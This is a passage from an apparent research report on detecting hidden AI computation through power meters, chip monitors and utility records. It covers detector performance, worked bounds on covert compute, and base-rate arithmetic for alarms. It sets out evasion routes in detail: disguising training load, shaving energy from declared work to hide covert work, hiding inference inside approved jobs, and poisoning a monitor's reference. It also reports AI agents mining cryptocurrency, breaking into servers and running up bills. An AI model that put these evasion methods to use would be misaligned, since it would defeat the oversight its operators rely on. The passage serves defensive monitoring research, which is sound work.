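The subtraction discourages sudden jumps. Suppose that in the next frame, the path's current row has a brightness of 0.5 and the row above has 2. Moving up one row scores 2 − 1 = 1, compared with 0.5 for staying put. Moving to an equally bright row three places away would score 2 − 3 = −1, so a single bright square there would not make the path jump.

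There are 23³⁶ possible paths, too many to try separately, so the algorithm works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path to each row. If two paths reach the same square, they can add the same scores from there on, so the one with the lower score can never overtake the other. After the last frame, the algorithm compares the best path's score with a threshold of about 0.91, which only 1% of simulated inference recordings exceed. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73 because its best path merely connected random bright squares.

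In simulated data, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at this 1% false-alarm rate, and it performed almost perfectly unless the line wandered very widely. A detector that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs when the line didn't wander, but only 23% when it wandered moderately. The training run made up 90% of the AI load in these tests, so they do not show that the tracker could find a small job in a busy building.

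The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An ordinary billing meter that records energy every quarter of an hour would be useless here, but a suitable meter doesn't have to be elaborate.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. At 43 of them, the tracker still detected training in at least 95% of the five-minute recordings. The strongest disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of recordings, but it worked less well over a whole day of observation. A disguised run that raised an alarm in only 3% of recordings would still do so three times as often as innocent work, and this difference adds up over many recordings. After a day, the test had caught 87% of the best-hidden runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Most of the remaining 13%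 would have stayed hidden however long the observation lasted.

In small experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, training with the two most effective disguises took 93% and 267% more compute to reach the same quality. Further tuning reduced the 93% to 81%. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model, which is many thousands of times larger.

### What the simulation leaves out

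Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real building to test their detector on. They took the training part of their simulation from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which bases its values on published measurements. For example, it assumes that the high-power phase takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle. They wrote the inference part themselves and did not compare it with measured data. The false-alarm rate depends almost entirely on how realistic this part is.

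Real training lines may also be weaker than an idealised model suggests. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives three reasons: chips draw more than idle power while they communicate, cycle length varies, and equipment smooths out the swings. The simulation includes the first two effects but leaves out equipment that could flatten the load completely. Operators have innocent reasons to install smoothing equipment, since large power swings cause problems for the electricity grid. *EasyRider* describes one such design. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the smoothing equipment and the accelerators, but this would require many more meters if the equipment sits inside each rack.

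Other work can resemble training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that trained no model, including inference at regular intervals and a cycle caused by power-control hardware. Three more elaborate classifiers each labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training. An alarm is therefore weaker evidence of training than it may seem, because it shows only that the load follows a similar schedule. This is more than a theoretical concern, since Wang and colleagues measured a regular cycle during inference, although they used an artificial stream of requests. An AI company that evaluates its models in large, evenly sized batches might well produce a similar cycle.

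### Departures from declared work

An observer can check whether a machine is doing the work its operator declared, instead of looking for training. Kimpson tested this approach with 23.4 hours of electrical current readings from one H200. The detector, an isolation forest, learned only from recordings of the permitted work (prefill, decode and idling). An isolation forest repeatedly splits a set of recordings at random values. An unusual recording tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so it receives a high score.

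The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise, though it was not trained on examples of any of them. Kimpson also ran it continuously, with an alarm whenever three of five successive windows looked unusual. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The shortest episodes lasted about five seconds, so it can detect much briefer activity than a building meter can.

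Declared work produced only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the machine was idle for most of that time. Less than half an hour was active inference, all of it decode. With so little data, the true rate during decode could be as high as about six false alarms an hour. The margin between declared work and training was also thin, with declared work scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 and the lowest training scores at about 0.66.

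The method depends on a good reference, meaning the recordings of permitted work and the alarm threshold derived from them. If the reference omits some legitimate work, the monitor usually raises an alarm whenever that work runs. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because it is easy to notice. If the reference contains training, the failure can be silent, because the monitor may treat hidden training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and later test the monitor with known training that closely resembles permitted work. An honest company would not deliberately contaminate its own reference, but a rogue AI already running on the machine could do so without the company knowing.

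Keeping the reference accurate may be difficult at a company that runs many models. Kimpson used a single model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a large open-weight model. Even in this simple case, references recorded on a single day wrongly flagged an average of 29% of decode from other days. Recording over several days mostly solved this, but nobody has tested how large a reference a company would need for dozens of models with constantly changing traffic.

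### Honest owners and rogue inference

Some of this is easier when the owner is honest, because the owner can say what each machine is supposed to do, let a monitor read the counters, and compare alarms with the schedule. But the rogue AI may control the software on the machine, as Palisade Research's agents did after breaking into servers, and could then falsify the counters. A cable probe or a building meter would still measure the real current.

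The larger problem is that the four studies detect training by an operator who claims to be doing something else, whereas a rogue AI would usually run a model that is already trained. Whether its activity stands out depends on what the machine is supposed to be doing.

| Expected work | Rogue activity | Would the readings reveal a mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any use of the accelerators | Yes, and a utilisation reading is enough |
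| Inference | Training or fine-tuning | Probably, if someone monitors the individual chip |
| Inference | Cryptocurrency mining | Probably, if someone monitors the individual chip |
| Training | Inference on separate accelerators | Probably, if someone checks each accelerator |
| Training | Inference on the same accelerators | Doubtful |
| Inference | More inference of the same kind | Usually not |
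| Small web application | An agent that calls a hosted model | No, because the machine uses no accelerator |

The clearest case is unauthorised training. For example, a rogue AI might fine-tune a copy of itself on a server that normally answers customers' questions. Kimpson's results suggest that a monitor on that server's accelerators would detect this within seconds. A meter for the whole building probably would not, because one server adds so little to the total.

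Power and chip readings could plausibly reveal cryptocurrency mining too. Rahman and Tajdari included mining in the non-AI work that their classifier had to separate from training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, although the tests did not include mining. The ROME agent's mining would be harder to detect because it happened during an authorised training job. If the mining had occupied whole accelerators, their readings might not have matched that job. But reinforcement learning already combines inference with training, and none of the four studies tested mining within such a mixture.

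These detectors could miss inference hidden inside declared training. If an unauthorised agent ran inside an approved fine-tuning job, as in Redwood Research's example, the accelerators would do both training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari, like Gargiulo and Kulp, strengthened their classifiers by teaching them to recognise training even when inference surrounds it, so the classifiers would probably label this mixture "training". That label would match the declaration, so nobody would investigate. A company could train a classifier to find unexpected inference within training, but it would need different examples, and the studies did not attempt this.

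On accelerators, rogue inference is hardest to detect when it runs alongside legitimate inference, which may also be the most common case. If a company runs an open-weight model for its staff and a rogue AI runs the same model on the same server, both produce the same mixture of prefill and decode. Kimpson's method can distinguish some kinds of inference, since it flagged all the prefill when the reference contained only decode and idling. It might also detect an unfamiliar model. But Kimpson did not test undeclared inference of a declared kind, and the reference for any real service would include both prefill and decode.

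The extra electricity may not help much either. Wang and colleagues found that energy use per generated token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 256. Most of the power goes to work that all the requests share, so a few more requests on a busy server add little to the total. Once the chip reaches its power limit, further requests slow every answer without raising power draw. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses the separate question of how much computation ran, whatever its kind.

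Researchers have paid less attention to inference because most proposed rules concern the training of large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute and warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. Even a better classifier could not distinguish authorised from unauthorised work when the two are physically the same.

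An honest owner can also compare the power readings with the server's request log. Power closely follows the number of requests in progress, so an accelerator that draws half its rated power while the log is empty needs an explanation. This comparison would work best when the server is quiet, such as at night, and it could expose a second copy of a model that answers requests outside the official service. It would not expose a rogue agent that sends its requests through the official service, because the log would list those requests too. The owner would then have to find out which account sent them and whether its holder knew.

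## How much hidden computation a power meter leaves room for

Power readings might put an upper limit on how much work a machine did, even if they can't show what kind of work it was. Every operation takes energy, so a machine that used far more electricity than its declared work needs probably ran something else too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, works out how much covert compute, meaning computation the operator doesn't declare, could pass such a check. The paper assumes a dishonest operator who controls the machine and an outside auditor who trusts only the meter.

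### Why one reading fits many workloads

The calculation starts from a simple equation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A machine's overhead is the power it draws whether or not it is computing, such as power for cooling and idle circuits. If every operation took the same energy, an auditor could calculate the amount of computation by subtracting the overhead and dividing the rest by the energy per operation.

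In practice, the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that one arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an A100. Suppose the chip draws 280 watts, of which 80 are overhead and 200 go into these operations. It could then be performing anywhere from 91 to 182 trillion operations per second. That whole range is below the chip's peak of 312 trillion, so the power reading alone can't narrow it.

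Energy per operation varies because a chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1. Multiplying zeros by zeros causes very little switching, while numbers with alternating bit patterns cause a lot. Changing only the bit patterns nearly doubled the energy per operation. The number format mattered more, with the most energy-intensive format (32-bit) using 13.5 times as much energy as the least (8-bit). Fetching the numbers from more distant memory added only about 4%, but the tests used work that rarely waits for memory. Voltage also matters, but the researchers could not control it on the cluster, so they assume a factor of about 1.5. A dishonest operator can vary all of these without a power meter revealing it.

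### The energy limit and the capacity limit

The method assumes that nobody can falsify the meter readings and that the declared work ran. Under these assumptions, covert work can only add to the energy total, so the auditor raises an alarm only if the total exceeds the most that the declared work could have used. An operator can hide covert work by running the declared work with as little energy as possible and using the saved energy for the covert work.

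Let *D* be the number of declared operations and *X* the number of covert ones. A declared operation takes between *r*₁ and *r*₂ units of energy, a covert one takes at least *c*, and the overhead for the whole period is between *O*₁ and *O*₂. The operator avoids an alarm if

*r*₁*D* + *cX* + *O*₁ ≤ *r*₂*D* + *O*₂

The left side is the energy the machine uses, and the right side is the most the auditor has to accept as honest. Rearranging gives

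*X* ≤ [(*r*₂ − *r*₁)*D* + (*O*₂ − *O*₁)] / *c*

The next step is to divide by the number of operations the machine could perform during the period in the declared format. This turns *X* into a share of the machine's capacity and *D* into the declared utilisation, *h*:

energy limit = *h*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) / *c* + *b*

Here *b* is the overhead term, the amount of covert work that the uncertainty in the overhead could pay for.

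Covert work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which is at most 1 − *h* of the period. It may use a faster number format. An A100, for example, can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If *s* is this speed ratio,

capacity limit = (1 − *h*)*s*

The bound on covert compute is the smaller of the two limits.

Suppose an operator declares half utilisation, a declared operation takes between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a covert one takes 0.5. The overhead term is 0.05 and the speed ratio is 2. Then

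energy limit = 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) / 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.45

capacity limit = (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1.0

The bound is 0.45 of the machine's capacity. If that capacity is 100 operations, the 50 declared ones could legitimately use 60 units of energy, but the operator can run them on 40. The 20 units saved are enough for 40 covert operations, and the uncertainty in the overhead leaves room for five more.

| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound |
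|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As declared work increases, the operator can hide more energy use but has less time for hidden computation. The operator chooses the utilisation, so the auditor has to plan for the worst case, which in this example is about 0.61 and occurs just below 70% utilisation.

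### What the A100 measurements show

For a real A100, the worst case occurs at a declared utilisation of 42%, where covert work could reach 1.16 times the most the chip could do in the declared format over the whole period. It can exceed that maximum because it runs in the faster 8-bit format. The 1.16 figure already assumes that the auditor can confirm the number format of the declared work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much energy covert work uses by running a fixed amount of 16-bit work in ten-second windows and adding increasing amounts of 8-bit work. Each extra operation used about 0.53 picojoules, and they adopted 0.51 to be cautious. They also measured the idle chip in several states, and it drew 62.9 watts when cold and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work.

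The 1.16 figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the declared work, the covert work and the overhead can all use their minimum energy in the same run. The researchers therefore also tried to cheat the meter directly. In the honest run, the chip did 16-bit work on numbers that take a lot of energy to process, then idled until the ten seconds were over. In the cheating run, it did the same number of operations on numbers that take less energy and filled some of the remaining time with 8-bit work, so the two runs used nearly the same energy. The largest covert load that stayed below the alarm threshold was 0.41 of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The true limit for this kind of check is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

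However, the hidden operations in this demonstration used only 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros by zeros. When the researchers measured part of a real language model, each operation used at least 2.5 picojoules. At that rate, the same energy would have been enough to use less than a tenth of the chip's capacity. The demonstration shows that a power meter can miss a large number of operations, but not that all of them could have been useful.

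### Extra checks and their assumptions

An auditor with more information could lower the bound considerably. In the table, each row keeps everything from the rows above it.

| What the auditor also knows or assumes | Worst-case covert compute |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work takes, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Covert work costs at least as much as the measured parts of a language model | 0.071 |
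| The chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 |
| The actual overhead, from a trusted reading | 0.030 |

The auditor would rerun the declared work on trusted hardware, using the same data, and measure its energy use. The operator could then no longer hide covert work by claiming that the data took a lot of energy to process. But the auditor would also need to know the operator's clock speed, because clock speed is linked to voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham say that nobody can yet verify the clock speed reliably. Without that verification, the bound stays at about 1.

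Even with the clock speed known, the result may not transfer perfectly between machines. The bound of 0.34 assumes an error of 0.05 picojoules per operation. Three other A100s used within 2 to 3% of the first one's energy per operation, which supports this assumption for identical chips. The error between different kinds of hardware is unknown. If it were 0.2 picojoules per operation, the bound would be about 0.54.

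The drop to 0.071 assumes that the operator wants to hide work that takes at least as much energy as the work the researchers measured. They measured two configurations of one layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight language model, after converting it to 8-bit numbers. They do not claim that all useful work takes at least this much energy. For a rogue AI running a language model, the assumption seems reasonable and may even underestimate the energy needed, because generating text constantly moves data from the chip's main memory, which takes far more energy than moving it within the processor.

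The last assumption needed to reach a bound of 0.059 is that the chip held data and was working throughout, so its overhead could not have been as low as a cold chip's. Most of the remaining bound comes from uncertainty about the overhead, so measuring the overhead directly would halve the bound again.

The researchers measured all these values on A100s and trusted the GPUs' built-in energy counters. An external meter would also register cooling and power-supply losses, which adds uncertainty. Energy storage could hide a training cycle, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, but it would not defeat this check because the operator would still have to recharge the battery through the same meter.

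### From one chip to a company

Kimpson, Baker and Graham do not extend the bound to a whole facility, partly because an operator could spread declared work unevenly among the chips. As a rough illustration, suppose the 0.059 figure applied to each of 100,000 accelerators and the operator could combine the hidden capacity. The covert work could then equal the full output of 5,900 accelerators, enough to run about 737 copies of a model that needs eight. Those 5,900 accelerators are almost 20 times the 300 that would trigger the alarm in the earlier ledger example.

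A power meter leaves much less room for hidden computation if the owner is honest and an intruder controls only part of the machine. The trick in the A100 experiment requires control over both the declared work and the covert work. An intruder who can use only the spare time can't reduce the energy that the authorised jobs use, and the owner can learn from past runs how much they usually take. If the owner in the numerical example knows that a declared operation takes between 0.98 and 1.02 units, the energy limit at half utilisation falls from 0.45 to 0.09, and the overhead term accounts for more than half of the remaining 0.09.

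An honest owner can also supply the clock speeds, number formats and idle power that an outside auditor would struggle to verify, as long as the intruder can't falsify them. Putting a separate meter on each server would prevent the intruder from pooling slack across the building. A copy of a large model on one server would then have to run within that server's slack, perhaps 6% of its capacity, and share memory with the authorised job. The intruder could instead spread the model across many servers, but this would slow it down and add network traffic.

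An intruder might stop or slow an authorised job and use its share of the electricity, so the energy total would look normal. To detect this, the owner would have to notice that the job's results were late or missing.

### One server on a large site

A meter on a whole site is far less sensitive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assumes about 1 kilowatt for each H100 or equivalent chip, or 8 kilowatts for a server with eight. The Meta data centre described earlier averaged 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and networking, which would put the same server at about 14 kilowatts. At a round figure of 10 kilowatts, one server is 0.003% of the load at a 300-megawatt site.

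Even 737 servers would draw only about 7.4 megawatts, or 2.5% of that site's load, and a change in the weather or in the amount of legitimate work could plausibly shift the load by as much. Hijacked servers may add even less, because many of them would have been drawing power for legitimate work anyway. The site's electricity bill is therefore almost useless for finding a rogue AI in an existing data centre.

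Utility records are better suited to finding whole unregistered facilities. A rogue AI would need such a facility only if it wanted its own hardware outside the known data centres, and people would presumably have to install that hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well utilities could find secret facilities under an international AI agreement. The utilities would look for a high load that stays steady day and night.

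| Continuous load | H100-equivalent chips | Known data centres worldwide | Other customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 335–1,325 above this size | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 kW | 100 | 10,000–30,000 above this size | Millions of medium-sized businesses in the United States alone |

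A 10-megawatt load is easy to notice, but its size does not show that it comes from AI. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. Satellite images could help, since a 10-megawatt data centre needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A 100-kilowatt facility, however, fits in a 12-metre container, and its air conditioning looks ordinary.

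One AI server draws 10 kilowatts, a tenth of the smallest size in the table. A constant load of that size would stand out in a house, because it is many times what a typical home uses, but not in a factory or a large office. The load may also be less steady than the utility expects, since the power used for inference varies with the number of requests.

### How utilities find illegal mines

Utilities already search for hidden computers because some cryptocurrency miners steal electricity. Eng, in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*, reports that 13,827 premises in Malaysia used electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025. This cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, RM4.57 billion (more than $1 billion, according to DW), or about RM330,000 per site. The Star reported the results of raids in *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized,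 629 arrested since 2022* (2026).

Utilities find many electricity thefts by subtraction, much as an AI company would calculate the residual in its compute ledger. A meter at a local transformer measures the electricity delivered to a group of customers, and the utility subtracts the total recorded by the customers' own meters. Malay Mail's *Surge in power theft cases reflects better tech, not more crime* (2026) reports that Malaysia found 379 cases of electricity theft in 2021 and 1,900 in 2025. These cases include theft for other purposes. The government credits the increase to transformer meters and to smart meters, of which it had installed 5.56 million by 2025. Inspectors also use drones and handheld heat detectors to find unusually hot buildings.

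The Bulgarian utility ERM Zapad treats technical losses of 2 to 3% as normal and investigates any substantial loss beyond that, according to Money.bg's *От битови нарушения към криптоферми*. One illegal crypto mine near Slivnitsa drew 1.5 to 2 megawatts, as much power as 150 to 200 AI servers, and had been running for about two and a half months. Remote metering also helped the utility find an illegal distillery that was stealing 150 to 200 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 6 to 8 kilowatts. A utility can therefore sometimes detect theft on the scale of a single AI server.

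Theft is easiest to notice on a line that should carry no electricity. Комсомольская правда's *В Усть-Илимске остановили нелегальное потребление электроэнергии майнинговым центром* describes a cryptocurrency mining centre in the Russian town of Ust-Ilimsk that the grid company had cut off for unpaid bills. When a meter later recorded electricity use on the disconnected line, inspectors found that the staff had broken into a transformer station and restored the connection.

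Smaller sites can still run for weeks before they are found. In July 2026, police in the Malaysian state of Johor raided four premises and seized 71 mining machines that had been running for about a month, according to Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026). If each machine drew about 3 kilowatts, the average site used about 53 kilowatts, roughly as much as five AI servers. The police and the utility found the sites through intelligence work, which may have involved more than meter readings. In Thailand, investigators looking into abnormal electricity use found 315 machines at 14 sites in five provinces, according to MGR Online's *มหาดไทย–PEA เดินหน้าปราบปรามเหมืองบิตคอยน์เถื่อน ลุยค้น 5 จังหวัด ยึดเครื่องขุด เสียหายกว่า 40 ล้าน* (2026).

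The number of discovered mines doesn't show how many the utilities have missed, but Malaysia's losses give some indication. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports that after several years of raids and better metering, a deputy minister still put the cost of electricity theft for mining at RM700 million a year.

These cases are easier to detect than a rogue AI's facility might be, because the miners took electricity without paying. If an AI or its helpers rented a warehouse and paid the bills, the transformer reading would match the customers' meters, leaving no gap to detect. The same applies to a hijacked server in a data centre, since its owner pays the bill. The utility would still have an account name and address, although these may not identify who is in charge. Money.bg notes that businesses that steal electricity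 often use shell companies or hired front people.

### Data-centre energy reporting

A utility could compare the large, steady loads on its network with a list of known data centres, which could help identify unlisted sites that pay their bills. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has begun gathering some of the information needed for such a list. In March 2026 it launched voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies there and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one data centre. In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) announced that the agency planned to make a survey mandatory.

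The agency published its proposal on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that about 1,400 respondents would have to file every year for data centres of 1 megawatt or more, and that the public can comment until 26 January 2027. The survey would start in 2027 and include separate data-centre areas within larger buildings, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The same article says that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal under which utilities must report customers using 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads.

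These thresholds are far too high to reveal a small deployment. At 10 kilowatts per server, 1 megawatt is about 100 servers and 50 megawatts is about 5,000. An annual total would also hide a short burst of activity, and it would arrive long afterward. The reports would be most useful as a list to check against. If a utility found a steady 5-megawatt load at a warehouse with no report on file, it would at least have a reason to ask what was inside.

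A facility that generates its own power could stay out of the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively straightforward way to hide at any scale, and they expect it to attract less attention as more legitimate data centres build their own power plants. The EIA's pilot surveys ask companies about on-site generation, but the operator of a secret facility is unlikely to respond.

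## Telling rogue AI from crime, error and waste

A steady load at a warehouse or an unexpected charge on a cloud bill is an anomaly, a difference between what somebody expected and what the record contains. It becomes a finding only when an investigator establishes the cause. When METR disclosed the theft of its API key, it had to clarify that outside attackers were responsible, not AI agents acting inside its evaluations, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports.

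### Idle machines and doubtful labels

Ordinary waste is probably the most common cause of unexplained consumption. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) analysed ten days of activity in autumn 2024 on a university cluster with 319 accelerators. Overall utilisation was 29%, and jobs that never used their accelerators took up 2.82% of the reserved time. If users had reserved the whole cluster throughout, that share would equal nine accelerators, about as many as one copy of a large open-weight model needs.

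More than a thousand of the idle jobs lasted under a minute, and nearly all of them finished successfully, which suggests that users had requested an accelerator by accident. Users also estimated run times poorly. Only about a fifth of the times they requested were within a factor of two of the actual time, so a company that treated every estimate outside that range as suspicious would have to investigate about four in five jobs.

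Interactive work wastes even more. *NotebookOS* (2025) examined notebook sessions, in which researchers run code piece by piece and often leave the session open while they think or go home. The reserved accelerators were idle more than 81% of the time, and nearly 70% of them went unused for the entire session.

Jobs can also occupy machines without ever starting properly. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) studied 40.1 million execution records from Alibaba and found that 52.7% were for jobs that never became ready to run, although nearly all had a machine with enough accelerators. This is a share of records, not machine time, so it doesn't mean that half of Alibaba's capacity was wasted.

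Idle accelerators can draw enough power to seem busy. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded 756 accelerators at an academic cluster every second for 31 days. In one job, an accelerator with a program loaded but almost nothing to do drew about 110 watts, compared with 35 watts after the program ended. Across jobs of at least two hours, accelerators spent 15% of their time in this loaded but idle state, which accounted for 10% of the energy. For another 24% of the time, they had no program loaded. An auditor who saw the extra power use without the activity readings might suspect hidden computation.

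An idle reservation is also a good hiding place for a rogue AI, because the reservation has a valid owner who isn't watching it. Activity readings would show that the accelerator was busy, but people expect a reserved accelerator to be busy.

It is harder to establish how often job labels are wrong. Lei and colleagues used keywords in the job records to sort jobs into training, inference and other work, and they warn that these categories are approximate. They also discarded readings that they couldn't reliably assign to a job. That is reasonable in a study of energy use, but someone looking for a rogue AI would be most interested in those readings.

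In some cases, a person approved the unexplained use without the authority to do so, and would prefer not to explain it. An employee might run a private project on company machines, or a department might install AI tools without asking the security team. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) calls such tools "shadow AI" and describes business units that deploy them with no technical review.

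### Runaway agents

AI agents can run up alarming bills without an intruder or any intent to misuse resources. Help Net Security describes a case from a later Mandiant report, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 model calls in under an hour. The incident cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a blog post from a small AI firm, adds that a financial-services company was using the agent to reconcile its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it.

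The agent made at least four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. It spent money more than forty times as fast as the thieves who used METR's key, and roughly 40% as fast as the Jet Night supplier whose calls cost a victim nearly $1 million. An alarm based on spending rate would have ranked this accident between the two crimes. Mandiant's March report advised companies to watch for sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens as a possible sign of an attack, but a looping agent could easily cause such a spike too.

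An agent may also start machines that nobody wanted. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that in May 2026 an agent with its operator's Amazon credentials started five large servers to scan a hobbyists' network and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. A server costing $5–10 a month could have done the job. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's billing data arrives about a day late, which is as long as this incident lasted. Whether the agent was rogue is debatable, since the operator never approved the servers but had given the agent the means to start them and set no spending limit.

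Outsiders can deliberately cause such loops without gaining any computing power. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a test by the security company Forcepoint, in which a research agent read a source that kept suggesting further topics. The agent made 500 tool calls before the test stopped it. An otherwise similar agent with a call budget and an automatic cut-off made one call. Forcepoint had not seen this attack outside its simulation.

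Counts of real incidents are less reliable than the cluster measurements because they depend on what companies make public. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, identified 344 cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. Runaway bills fall under its category of financial harm, which has 10 cases in a chart but 19 in the text.

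### The arithmetic of a rare event

Rogue AI is presumably much rarer than theft or waste, which limits how much anyone can infer from an alarm. Suppose a cloud provider has one million accounts and a rogue AI is using five of them. The provider's spending alarm detects 90% of rogue accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Its identity check also detects 90% of rogue accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Assume for now that the two systems' errors are independent.

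| | All accounts | Flagged by the spending alarm | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Everything else | 999,995 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share that are rogue | 0.0005% | 0.4% | 29% |

Only about one spending alert in 220 flags a rogue account, although the alarm is 99.9% accurate on ordinary accounts, because ordinary accounts outnumber rogue ones by about 200,000 to 1. An alert multiplies the odds that an account is rogue by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the spending alarm that is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, which raises the odds from 1 to 200,000 to 1 to 222. If the identity check also raises an alert, the odds are multiplied by another 90, which makes them 90 to 222, or a probability of 29%. However, a provider that requires both alerts misses more rogue accounts, almost one in five.

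Security researchers call the neglect of such odds the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found the problem still unsolved. Most machine-learning detectors had false-alarm rates of around 1%, and only rare exceptions reached 0.1%. The spending alarm in the example is about as good as the best of these detectors. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would produce 10,000 false alerts, and about one alert in 2,200 would be correct.

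Alarms are more likely to be right in a narrower search. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's review of 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs, which found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Anthropic's models had affected real organisations. If the two alarms performed as well on those runs, the spending alarm would be right about 4% of the time and the two together about 78%. But these agents were practising attacks, so the rate of such incidents among agents doing office work may be far lower. The count also includes only the incidents that Anthropic's reviewers recognised.

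### When two alarms have one cause

False alarms from different indicators are seldom independent, because one event tends to affect several records. A company launching a product may request a higher quota, rent machines in a new region and double its spending in the same week. Request volume and cost are even more closely related, since each call costs money. Suppose the second alarm goes off for 30%, instead of 1%, of the accounts that the spending alarm wrongly flagged. The pair then produces 300 false alerts, and the chance that an alert is correct falls from 29% to 1.3%.

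Comparing spending with identity records avoids some of this overlap, because a product launch doesn't usually change who holds the account. Stolen accounts are harder to rule out, because they may well have both unusual spending and an unfamiliar user. Suppose that criminals control 200 of the million accounts and that each alarm detects 90% of them too. The accounts that trigger both alarms would include 162 stolen ones, about ten innocent ones and four with a rogue AI. Only 2.3% of these alerts would involve a rogue AI, although 94% would involve some kind of misuse.

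Alarms based on volume or price can also miss the same cases. An AI that keeps its use low would probably escape all of them, so adding more would not help much.

### Evidence of who was acting

To separate an AI acting by itself from a person using an AI, investigators need records of what the agent did and why. They can start by comparing when the agent acted with when the anomalies occurred. If an agent is active 10% of the time, a single unrelated anomaly has a 10% chance of coinciding with its activity, but the chance that five unrelated anomalies would all coincide with it is 1 in 100,000. The ROME team found a repeated coincidence of this kind after first suspecting a misconfiguration or an outside break-in. At a company where thousands of agents run around the clock, some agent is active at every moment, so investigators have to find the specific command that started the machine or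 sent the traffic.

A matching command shows that an AI carried out the action, but a person may still have ordered it, so investigators next have to find out where the instructions came from. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which agents fixed their own faults and changed internet addresses without an operator, but a suspected criminal had supplied the prompt, the agent instructions and the playbooks for finding credentials. The agent that Symantec's decoy exposed also had human instructions to keep itself supplied with models. Investigators also have to read the web pages and files that the agent processed, because an outsider may have hidden instructions in them.

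The attack on Hugging Face is a stronger example of an AI acting by itself. The security company Akamai describes a two-and-a-half-day intrusion that nobody directed, with 17,600 recorded actions. OpenAI had started the agent to evaluate its hacking ability, so people set the general task, but they did not decide to attack another company. Outsiders can judge this because OpenAI and Hugging Face both published what they found. A victim with only its own logs would have seen the commands but not the task that led to them.

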